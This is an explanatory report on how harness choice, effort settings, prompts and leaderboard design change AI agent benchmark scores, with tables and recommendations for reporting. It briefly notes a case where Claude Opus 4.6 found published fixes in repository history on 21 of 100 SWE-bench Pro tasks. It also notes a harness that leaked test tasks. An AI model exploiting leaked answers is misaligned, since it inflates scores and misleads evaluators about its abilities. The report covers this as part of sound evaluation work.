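A model that scores poorly in another company's harness doesn't necessarily need its native harness to do better. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks, three times each, in Claude Code, in their native harnesses and in OpenCode. GPT-5.5's average score was 0.019 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code, and Kimi's was 0.055 higher. In OpenCode, the gains over Claude Code were 0.014 and 0.046. Switching to OpenCode therefore gave most of the improvement, and the native harnesses added less than 0.01 more.

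*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, found that Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all did better in their native harnesses than in AppSciAgent, the benchmark's common harness. A setup fault probably doesn't explain the gap, because AppSciAgent never crashed or ran out of turns. But Claude Code used about 1.5 times as many tokens as AppSciAgent with Opus 5 and three times as many with Opus 4.8. In the setting where Opus 5 used about the same number of tokens in both harnesses, it scored higher in AppSciAgent. Claude Code's advantage may therefore come from doing more work rather than from a special fit with Claude.

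Some models have scored higher outside their native harness. In Li and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher in Pi than in Codex. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* gave Kimi K3 30 trials in each of 12 setups. The model solved 17 in its native Kimi Code, 20 in Codex and 15 in OpenCode. These differences are only a few tasks each and could be luck, but they don't support the belief that native harnesses are best.

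### Which models lose the most in a generic harness?

Ramp, a business-software company, ran a larger set of models in late 2026, both in their native harnesses and in a generic harness with only bash. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. The table shows the three models that lost the most in the generic harness and the three that lost the least:

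| Model | Intelligence index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 points |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 points |

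Across 13 models, those with a higher index tended to lose fewer points (p = 0.051). But the index accounts for only 30% of the variation in losses. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points, while Muse Wonder, with almost the same index, lost 0.8.

The pattern may partly depend on who developed the model. OpenAI's models had two of the three largest losses, while Anthropic's two models lost almost nothing or gained. Strength also seems to matter, since CAIS found that weaker models lost more within a single family. Moving from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered GPT-5.4's score by 4.2 points, GPT-5.4 mini's by 12.4 and GPT-5.4 nano's by 14.7. CAIS also mentions a gap of 25% for the older GPT-5.

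Both generic harnesses offer only a command line. OpenAI's models may do worse in them because they have no tool for editing files, rather than because they are running outside Codex. The good results of GPT-5.5 in deepagents and GPT-6 Astra in Pi fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by adding an editing tool to Terminus 2.

These losses are large enough to change which model ranks higher. GPT-6.1 Terra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 2.6 points in the native harnesses but trails it by 10.6 in the generic one.

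### Harnesses tuned on the benchmark

A developer can also adjust a harness to a particular benchmark. Epoch AI warns that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the test. The method in *Meta-Harness* automates this adjustment by rewriting the harness based on the results of earlier attempts. *Meta-Harness* acknowledges that the resulting harness is specialized to Terminal-Bench 2.0, and it searched the code for text copied from particular tasks to check that it didn't contain answers. That check can't rule out subtler tuning, such as instructions that suit the benchmark's typical tasks and containers but would be useless elsewhere.

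The tuned harness had a small measured advantage. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, and the next-best harness on the leaderboard, Goose, scored 35.5%. With Claude Opus 4.6, it led the hand-built Terminus-KIRA by 1.7 points. But developers of leading harnesses tune them too, often by hand over many months, so these leads are over other tuned harnesses. An independent tester who uses an untuned harness could find a larger gap.

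The gains from tuning a harness with one model may not carry over to another. *AutoSaddler* (2026), which proposes a rival to the Meta-Harness tuning method, tuned harnesses with Claude Opus 4.6 and then ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in them on GAIA2. Averaged over three runs, Haiku scored 30.0% in the default harness, 30.2% in the one tuned by Meta-Harness and 35.6% in the one tuned by AutoSaddler. The last score is well above the others, so tuning can help a model it wasn't done for. However, the comparison comes from AutoSaddler's own developers, who had a strong incentive to get the most out of their method.

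### Models trained in one harness

A developer can train a model to suit a particular harness instead of adapting the harness. Developers commonly train coding agents by collecting session records from a harness and having the model imitate the successful ones. The model may then learn habits that work only in that harness.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four models trained for coding, and the general models they were built from, in four harnesses. The table gives pass rates on SWE-bench Verified. An asterisk marks a score that *DCAS* took from an earlier report.

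| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before coding training | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6%* | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2%* | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5%* | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before coding training | 25.2%* | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7%* | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

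The Nebius model was trained on OpenHands sessions and scores 29.3 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego has a larger drop, to 8.4% in OpenCode, but a setup fault caused it. The model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't read, so most of its trials contained no usable action.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused the gaps, because the general models' scores differ by fewer points between harnesses. But a model that starts at 29% has fewer points to lose, which weakens this argument. Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than any of the three coding models built from it. The Nebius model does fit the argument, since it lost 59% of its score while the model it came from lost 44%.

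The four coding models' OpenHands scores, marked with asterisks, come from earlier reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured all the scores in the other harnesses themselves. The 29-point fall therefore reflects a change of tester as well as a change of harness, and may include some of the other differences between reported and independent scores.

Two other studies give better evidence, because they trained the same starting model in different harnesses and tested the results themselves. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model either in ZeroClaw alone or in three harnesses together, using the same tasks:

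| Training | Score in ZeroClaw | Score in OpenClaw | Score in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training the model in the ZeroClaw harness raised its score in that harness by 13.5 points, but raised its scores in two harnesses that were new to it by only 3.3 and 4.6 points. Training in all three raised its score in Codex, one of the two new harnesses, by 20.3 points, so the model could do much better in Codex than it did after training only in ZeroClaw.

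In one test, *SKT* (2026) found that training a model on sessions from a different harness gave about half the gain of training it on sessions from the harness used for the test. A small Qwen model scored 4.94 in the deepagents harness without training, 9.29 after training on OpenCode sessions and 13.62 after training on deepagents sessions. Training in the harness used for the test gave the best result in all four comparisons.

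A developer that trains and tests a model in the same harness can honestly report a score that an independent tester won't get in a different one. The direct evidence for this effect comes from open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic may train in a wider range of harnesses, which would help explain why their strongest models often do as well in neutral harnesses as in the companies' own.

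### Effort levels, prompts and missing tasks

Two testers can use the same model in the same harness and still get different scores because of a setting. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do. *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday computer tasks, ran GPT-6 Sol in Codex at five effort levels:

| Effort level | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
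| Pass rate | 29.9% | 28.6% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

Scores at medium and maximum effort differ by 13 tasks, or 17 percentage points. Using Qwen Code instead of Codex at high effort lowered the score from 39.0% to 32.5%, or by five tasks. An independent tester who runs a model at its default effort level could therefore get a much lower score than a developer who used the maximum, even in the developer's own harness. Scores don't rise steadily with effort, so some of these differences are due to chance.

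A change of prompt can make a new model look better than the old one. According to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.42% for Opus 4.6, but used a modified prompt for Opus 4.6. The half-point difference is too small to attribute to the model when the prompt also changed. The Opus 4.6 score is an average over 25 trials, so it isn't inflated by choosing the best of several runs.

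Developers also leave out tasks that won't run on their systems. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484. If a model solves 75% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%, so leaving out those tasks adds at most 3.4 points to a reported score of 75%.

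The real effect of leaving out tasks is probably much smaller. Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard without the 16 tasks it leaves out, and the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of those 16 in earlier runs, so they aren't all impossible. Missing tasks can't explain a gap as large as the 8.3 points for GPT-5.1.

### What release announcements leave out

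Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in the same week around the start of September 2026, each with a table of benchmark scores. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the new models' published scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that the figures in these tables came from more than one experiment.

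According to Google's notes, rival models' scores are the ones their own developers reported unless marked otherwise, and the rival scores on DeepSWE come from a public leaderboard. Meta combined its own tests of rivals with leaderboard scores and other developers' figures. OpenAI's table repeats a row of four Terminal-Bench 4 scores from Anthropic's announcement in the same order, then adds one from Google's. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published a few days later, also repeats the 67.4% and 74.1% on DeepSWE and two of the Terminal-Bench 4 scores.

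Copying a rival's published score is reasonable if both runs used the same setup, and may be fairer than running the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But, as Marie argues, a company may test its own new model in its newest harness at the highest effort level, while the rivals' figures come from older or less favorable runs. The scores then look directly comparable to readers even though the setups differed.

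The announcements don't contain enough information to check this. Repeating a run requires the harness version, system prompt, tools, effort level, limits on time and tokens, retry rules, and number of attempts. Marie found very few of these details in the published results. But CAIS names its harness, processors, memory and time limits, and Epoch AI publishes its full prompt and token limits, so an outsider could come close to repeating their tests.

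Without these details, readers can't explain even very large disagreements. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and Meta reported 68.3% for the same model. On AutomationBench the two companies disagree by more than 20 points:

| AutomationBench | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

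The harness, tools, limits, scoring or version of the benchmark could each explain the difference. Claude leads GPT-5.6 Sol in both tables, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. But taking each model's score from a different table could put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead by 20 points or Claude ahead by 31.

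## What do standardized leaderboards hold fixed, and what do they miss?

A standardized leaderboard is meant to prevent the mixing of scores from different experiments. One organization runs every model, or sets rules for everyone who submits a score. But the leaderboards differ in what they hold fixed:

| Leaderboard | Held fixed | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench "Bash Only" | tasks, harness, prompt | model |
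| SEAL, for SWE-bench Pro | tasks | model, and for some entries the harness and turn limit |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) | tasks, evaluation runner | model, harness |
| Terminal-Bench | tasks, time limits, computing resources | model, harness, settings |
| Harness Leaderboard | model, reasoning effort | harness |

### One harness for every model

SWE-bench's Bash Only leaderboard comes closest to varying the model alone. The SWE-bench team runs every model in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, with the same configuration. The team makes general fixes to the harness but doesn't tune it for higher scores. Those changes still affect how models are run. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, while version 2 uses tool calls and leaves the temperature unset. The team warns that scores from the two versions aren't necessarily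 comparable, so readers need to check the version number beside each score.

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the top ten results from a full run of the models current at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, but the next three models were within 1.2 points, or six tasks, so the four are too close to rank. Willison notes that a shared prompt makes the comparison fair but leaves the quality of each company's harness unmeasured.

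GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%. Both it and Opus 4.5 scored within about a point of their results in the harness that Epoch AI upgraded that month, and 4 to 7 points below the figures their developers reported.

Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, runs the SEAL leaderboard. The footnotes to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describe three setups, though the leaderboard appears to use a single harness. Five of the 25 models ran in mini-SWE-agent. The other 20 ran in SWE-agent, some with 250 turns and no cost limit, others with 50 turns and a cost limit.

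The five models that ran in mini-SWE-agent hold the top five places, so part of their lead could come from the harness. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 6.0 points, but the two ran in different harnesses. Most of that lead probably comes from the model, because CAIS found a 5.3-point lead with both models in Terminus 2.

The top five scores may also include some copied answers. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, cites a March 2026 bug report about mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. In 21 of 100 tasks, Opus 4.6 found the published fix in the repository's history, which SWE-agent hides from the model. The maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale hasn't published which version of the harness produced each score.

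Limits and effort levels matter on this leaderboard too. Scale first reported 23.3% for GPT-5 and now lists 41.8% for GPT-5 at high effort, with both run in SWE-agent. Longer sessions, more reasoning or both could explain the rise.

### Seven scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro look like a clear harness effect: 45.9% on SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. But it isn't clear who produced the second one. Quesma (2026) includes it in a chart, marked as self-reported, without naming who ran it. Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie, ran the same model in Claude Code and got a much lower score, according to Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*. The table adds the scores from CAIS and Anthropic:

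| Harness | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus 2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own setup | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | not stated | 55.4% |

The five scores in the middle are within 2.1 points of each other. Chance could easily produce differences that small, so the data don't support Augment Code's claim that its product is the best of the group. The scores suggest that several quite different harnesses, including one with only a command line, get about the same result from this model.

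The often-quoted gap of 9.5 points is the difference between the highest and lowest of these seven scores. The two Claude Code scores alone are 5.6 points apart, or 41 tasks, which is more than chance would usually produce. Differences in harness version, effort level or access to the published fixes could explain that gap, but nobody can check without knowing who ran the higher-scoring test.

### Several harnesses on one evaluation runner

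Princeton's HAL varies the harness as well as the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 trials that covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks include web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service. Comparable scores were scarce before then, as only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same harness.

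HAL's software is an evaluation runner, although its team calls it a harness. A developer connects an agent by writing one Python function named "run" that takes in tasks and returns the agent's answers. The runner sets up a container or virtual machine for each task, copies in the files, enforces time limits, logs every call to the model and grades the result. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which shortens a benchmark run from weeks to hours.

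According to *About HAL*, developers don't have to change their agents' code, but Kapoor and colleagues modified several harnesses, for example to make them work with models from other companies. Some harnesses had also failed without reporting an error, which lowers a score without anyone noticing.

HAL's main results compare two harnesses on only three of the nine benchmarks: CORE-Bench Hard, SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 of the 500 tasks) and Online Mind2Web. On the first two, the team ran a harness designed for the benchmark and a "generalist" harness of its own. The team also ran some models in two harnesses on GAIA. The table shows some of the largest gaps for a single model:

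| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini, low effort | generalist, 6% | SWE-agent, 54% | 48 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | o3 | generalist, 0% | SWE-agent, 46% | 46 points |
| GAIA | Claude Opus 4.1, high effort | Open Deep Research, 25.4% | generalist, 68.5% | 43.1 points |
| CORE-Bench Hard | GPT-5 | generalist, 11.1% | CORE-Agent, 26.7% | 15.6 points |
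| Online Mind2Web | o4-mini, low effort | Browser-Use, 18.3% | SeeAct, 31.7% | 13.4 points |

The 68.5% comes from a later run on the leaderboard's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, so the harness may have changed in the meantime.

A setup fault could well explain the two largest gaps. In the generalist harness, OpenAI's models solved between 0% and 12% of the repair tasks, while the Claude models solved between 24% and 46%. In SWE-agent, both groups scored about 50%. The o3 run that solved nothing cost $586, so the model did a lot of work. o4-mini at low effort scored 58.2% on GAIA in the generalist harness, so the problem seems specific to this combination of harness, models and repair tasks. Only the session records could show whether the models failed to fix the bugs or the runner failed to receive their fixes.

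Kapoor and colleagues conclude that harnesses designed for one benchmark beat the generalist one. CORE-Agent scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons and SWE-agent in 11 of 12. But on GAIA, which they left out of this analysis because the results were incomplete, the generalist harness scored higher in 6 of the 9 cases where the paper gives both scores.

On the 300 tasks of Online Mind2Web, which company's model comes first depends on the harness. GPT-5 leads in SeeAct with 42.3%. In Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 leads with 40.0% and GPT-5 comes seventh with 32.0%. Kapoor and colleagues' summary is that Claude models do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models do better in SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 36.3% in Browser-Use and 30.3% in SeeAct.

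### Costs and session records

HAL reports each run's cost alongside its accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored 2.3 points lower. HAL overstates costs for harnesses that benefit from caching, because it counts repeated text at full price.

Because evaluations were expensive, the HAL team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, which would have cost an estimated $20,000, and ran most configurations only once. The single runs weaken one of HAL's better-known findings, that more reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. With one run on as few as 33 tasks, chance could easily hide a small gain. "High" effort for the Claude models also meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

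OpenAI's models may have been at a small disadvantage throughout, because HAL uses the older Chat Completions API, which drops their earlier reasoning.

HAL's team also used GPT-5, with a tool called Docent, to search thousands of session records for specific behaviors. When people checked samples of what GPT-5 had flagged, 87% to 100% of the flags were right, but this check doesn't measure how many cases it missed.

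The search covered 1,634 session records from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle in its harness or environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles were much rarer in successful trials. On CORE-Bench, they appeared in 40% of failures and 11% of successes. Without them, the agent might still have failed later for another reason.

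Some obstacles came from conflicting instructions. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells the agent to return an empty answer if it can't find the information. The Browser-Use harness tells it to return some text and set a "success" field to false. When models followed the harness's instructions and explained why they had no answer, they lost points because the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

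The most serious discovery was a data leak in a harness from tau-bench's official code. The harness showed the model example conversations before each task, and the examples included actual test tasks. HAL's team had spent about $1,000 running models in this harness and excluded all the results. The final scores alone would not have revealed the leak, and a tester who trusted the official harness would have published inflated scores.

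### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

In November 2025, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% on CORE-Bench Hard, with 19 of 45 tasks solved in CORE-Agent, HAL's standard harness for the benchmark. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, where it solved 35 tasks and scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how HAL's team checked the result.

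Carlini had also found errors in the grading. To allow for rounding and noise, the benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. When all three were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The HAL team regraded these answers by hand and removed one task whose dataset was no longer online. Opus 4.5's score was then 42 of 44 tasks, or 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

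The rise from 42% to 95.5% overstates the harness effect, because *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's table of results, lists a hand-checked score only for the Claude Code run. The same grading errors may have lowered CORE-Agent's score too. The fair comparison is between 42% and 78%, since the automatic grader produced both scores. That gap of 16 tasks is statistically significant regardless of which tasks each harness solved (p below 0.02).

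Carlini also ran three other Claude models in Claude Code. The CORE-Agent scores in this table are the better of two effort levels:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |

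Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than the older Opus 4.1 when both ran in CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher when both ran in Claude Code. Anyone who relied on CORE-Agent, the common harness, would have concluded that Anthropic's new model was no better at this work than its predecessor, and possibly worse.

Kapoor offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

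Another HAL result is weak evidence against the second explanation. *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, HAL's page on the model, gives a score of 33.3% in the generalist harness, which has few instructions specific to the benchmark. If detailed instructions were the main problem, the model should have done better there than in CORE-Agent. But HAL's team built both harnesses on the same software library, smolagents, so a weakness in the library could have lowered both scores. Running Opus 4.5 in an unrelated harness, such as OpenCode, would help distinguish these explanations. If it also scored close to 78% there, a special fit with Claude Code would be an unlikely cause.

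### The case for a common harness and the case against

A common harness makes models comparable and prevents developers from gaining an advantage by building a better harness or tuning it to the benchmark. It also lets small developers without a product like Claude Code compete on the same terms. If the harness is simple and public, others can easily rerun it.

A common harness can still favor one company's models, as the Online Mind2Web results show, and it can also understate what every model can do. Until Carlini's test, the best score on CORE-Bench was 51%, which suggested that the benchmark would stay useful for some time.

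HAL's team had assumed that models and harnesses were loosely connected, so one harness could work for every model. After the CORE-Bench result, Kapoor wrote that this assumption might no longer hold, and that HAL was considering finding harnesses that suit particular models. Kapoor also expects model developers to gain from training models in their own harnesses, at the expense of companies that build harnesses for other people's models.

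Native harnesses avoid a poor fit between model and harness, but their scores combine the effects of both, and frequent updates make even two scores for the same product hard to compare.

The CORE-Bench result is strong evidence against treating a score in any one harness as the limit of what a model can do. It is weaker evidence against common harnesses in general, because CORE-Agent was built when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks. Other common harnesses have done much better with strong models. In Liu and Han's tests on repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent scored within 2 points of its result in Claude Code, and on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.5 did about as well in Terminus 2 as in Anthropic's own setup.

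A test of whether Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 should run both models in the same several harnesses, because their ranking reversed between CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues' reliability analysis of HAL's data also supports using several harnesses.

### Lists of pairs and rankings of harnesses

Terminal-Bench lets submitters choose the harness and lists it alongside the model. New harnesses can therefore appear without the organizers running them, but the leaderboard lacks many of the model-harness combinations that would separate the model's effect from the harness's.

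Some lists of pairs give more detail. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, which tests how well agents extend their own code over many requests, also gives the effort level and the exact harness version. GPT-6 Astra appears twice:

| Codex version | Effort | Solved | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.153.3 | extra high | 31.6% | $3.87 |
| 0.159.2 | medium | 29.1% | $1.33 |

The scores differ by only five of 196 requests, but the higher one cost almost three times as much. The list shows that the effort level and the harness version changed together, so a reader can't attribute the difference to either one with certainty.

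Ranking harnesses from a list of model-harness pairs can be misleading. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* lists each harness's best pass rate with any model. Codex comes first with 25%, while Claude Code has 15.8% and Grok CLI has 6.6%. These harnesses mostly run their own developers' models, so the order may reflect the models more than the harnesses. A harness that more people have tried with more models also has more chances to get a high score.

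joelniklaus's *Harness Leaderboard*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares coding harnesses while holding the model fixed. The user picks a model and a reasoning effort, and gets a ranking of harnesses and a chart of cost against accuracy. This helps people choose a harness for a model they have already picked. The leaderboard can't show which model is best, and the top harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. The cost chart may be more useful than the ranking, because harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate.

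### How current the leaderboards are

The leaderboards whose organizers run the models themselves have fallen behind new releases. HAL has grown to 26,597 trials, but the Princeton team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, such as how consistently an agent behaves. The newest models in HAL's CORE-Bench table date from November 2025. HAL is still useful for studying how models and harnesses interact, but it no longer shows which agents are best.

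The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models on SEAL are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Morph found the leaderboard unchanged between July and October 2026, when Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were already available. Scale has meanwhile released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark. Snorkel AI's lists of pairs are more current and include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

Old scores can also stop applying when a provider changes a model but keeps its name. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which serves open models, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version without changing the name testers use to call it, so runs from before and after the switch used different models.

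### What Harbor and Inspect standardize

Shared evaluation runners save testers from each writing the same software. Harbor, one such runner, starts the containers, launches the harness and grades the results. CAIS used it for its SWE-bench Pro tests and published its version of the tasks in Harbor's format so that others can run them the same way. During its first large runs, CAIS also found several faults in Harbor and contributed fixes that benefit all Harbor users. However, a fault in a shared runner can affect many published scores at once.

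Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, offers ready-made versions of many benchmarks, isolated environments for running them and a viewer for session records. It also includes a simple ReAct harness, but testers can connect their own instead. Two testers who both use Inspect standardize the runner, and if both also use the ReAct harness, they standardize most of the agent too.

A shared runner removes differences in how testers prepare and grade tasks, but the harness, effort level and API provider can still vary. Both of o4-mini's scores on SWE-bench Verified Mini, 6% and 54%, came from the same runner.

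## How should an agent score be run and reported?

How to run and report a test depends on what the score is meant to show. A test that works for choosing a coding product may be useless for ranking the models inside those products. Hardy and colleagues recommend deciding what a result should mean, identifying which source of uncertainty limits it, and spending the budget on reducing that uncertainty. They project that this could cut the cost of ranking models across varied tasks by up to 83%.

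| Claim | What to run | Error this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | Both models in at least two common harnesses | One harness happens to suit one model |
| Product P is the better purchase | The exact model-harness pairs on sale, at the buyer's settings | A score from one harness doesn't carry over to another |
| Model A can do at least this well | Several strong harnesses, with a record of the effort spent | A poor harness hides ability, or tuning on the test inflates the score |

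To compare models, the tester should run them in two harnesses that differ in substance, unlike HAL's two for CORE-Bench, which were built on the same software library. Adding a second harness often improves a model ranking more than adding tasks does. If the models finish in the same order in both harnesses, the order probably doesn't depend on one harness's quirks. If the orders differ, the tester should publish both, because an average would hide the difference.

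To help a buyer choose a product, the tester should run the release the buyer would install, at the effort level they would pay for, and preferably on the kind of work they do.

Testers tune prompts and settings to estimate the best a model can do, but this tuning can inflate the score. *Best Practice* (2026), written by government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US and the UK, recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets. The tester examines two to five tasks closely, adjusts prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and takes the final score from the remaining 20 to 30%.

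The split makes the final score less precise because it would leave only 146 to 219 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for computing it. The 95% margin on a score of 58% would grow from about 3.6 points either way to between 6.5 and 8. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few tasks could reasonably tune on a smaller share.

The tester should also report how many harnesses and settings they tried, including the ones they discarded. A score of 60% on the first attempt is a different result from 60% after fifty rounds of tuning, even if the final tasks stayed unseen.

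### Before the main run

The tester should first reproduce a known score, obtained with the harness under test, to catch faults in the setup. The Network recommends starting with small runs and checking that results roughly match the developer's reported scores. It suggests using the set of two to five tasks for this check, but that is too few because a score on five tasks moves in steps of 20 points. Five tasks can show only that the agent starts and that its patches apply.

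Next, the tester should fix and record every version. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model that were about ten points apart. The two tests had used different harnesses. The maintainers of one harness had since moved its version label, so it was hard to tell which version had been used.

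A container label such as "latest" can later point to different software. A digest is safer because it is computed from the container's contents and changes whenever they do. Providers also point a model's name to a newer model without notice, so the record should include the dated model version, if there is one, and the date of the run.

### Limits, reruns and task-by-task results

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the remaining steps matter. They ran three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice per combination. The bare harness had no compaction and no retries after tool failures. The improved harness added both and offered fewer tools. The full harness also checked the model's work, detected loops and could return to an earlier state. The table shows average pass rates:

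| Model | Bare | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Every trial had a limit of 50 steps, but the same limit can affect some configurations more than others. According to the session records, some trials in the bare harness reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, so the limit may explain part of that harness's lower score. A tester should count how many trials end at each limit in each configuration. If the counts differ a lot, the tester should raise the limit and run all the configurations again.

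Rerunning at least one configuration shows how much the score varies by chance, and smaller differences between configurations take more runs to detect. In this experiment, the two runs of each of the nine combinations differed by at most one task in 100. That is surprisingly close, because in other studies of repair tasks, 12 to 14% of outcomes changed between runs, which would typically move a score by about three tasks in 100. Zhang and colleagues give only pass rates for the two runs, so it is unclear whether these agents were unusually consistent or something made the runs less independent than they should have been.

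Comparing the results of two models or two harnesses task by task shows whether a lead is larger than chance would explain, and whether it comes from one group of similar tasks.

Task-by-task counts would also help readers interpret the experiment's ranking reversals. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of nine cases. Six is the most this design can produce, because two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three harnesses must rank them the same way. The researchers treat the reversals as confirmation that the best model depends on the harness, but if the models were equally good and luck decided their order in each harness, six reversals would still occur 47% of the time. The gain from the bare harness to the full one is much better supported, since all three models gained 8 to 14 points in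 both runs.

Finally, the tester should report cost beside the pass rate, so that readers can see what the extra points cost. With GLM-5.1, the full harness scored 9 points higher than the improved one and cost 54% more. With GPT-5.4, it scored 5 points higher and cost 4% more. The bare harness was the cheapest for two of the models but the most expensive for GPT-5.4. The tester should also report token counts, because prices change.

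### What Zhang and colleagues want testers to disclose

Zhang and colleagues argue that readers can't use scores on long tasks to compare models unless the tester discloses the harness. A valid comparison either uses one harness for every model or deliberately varies the harness and reports its effect. The smallest design for the second method runs each of two models in both of two harnesses, with the same tasks, environment and stopping rules.

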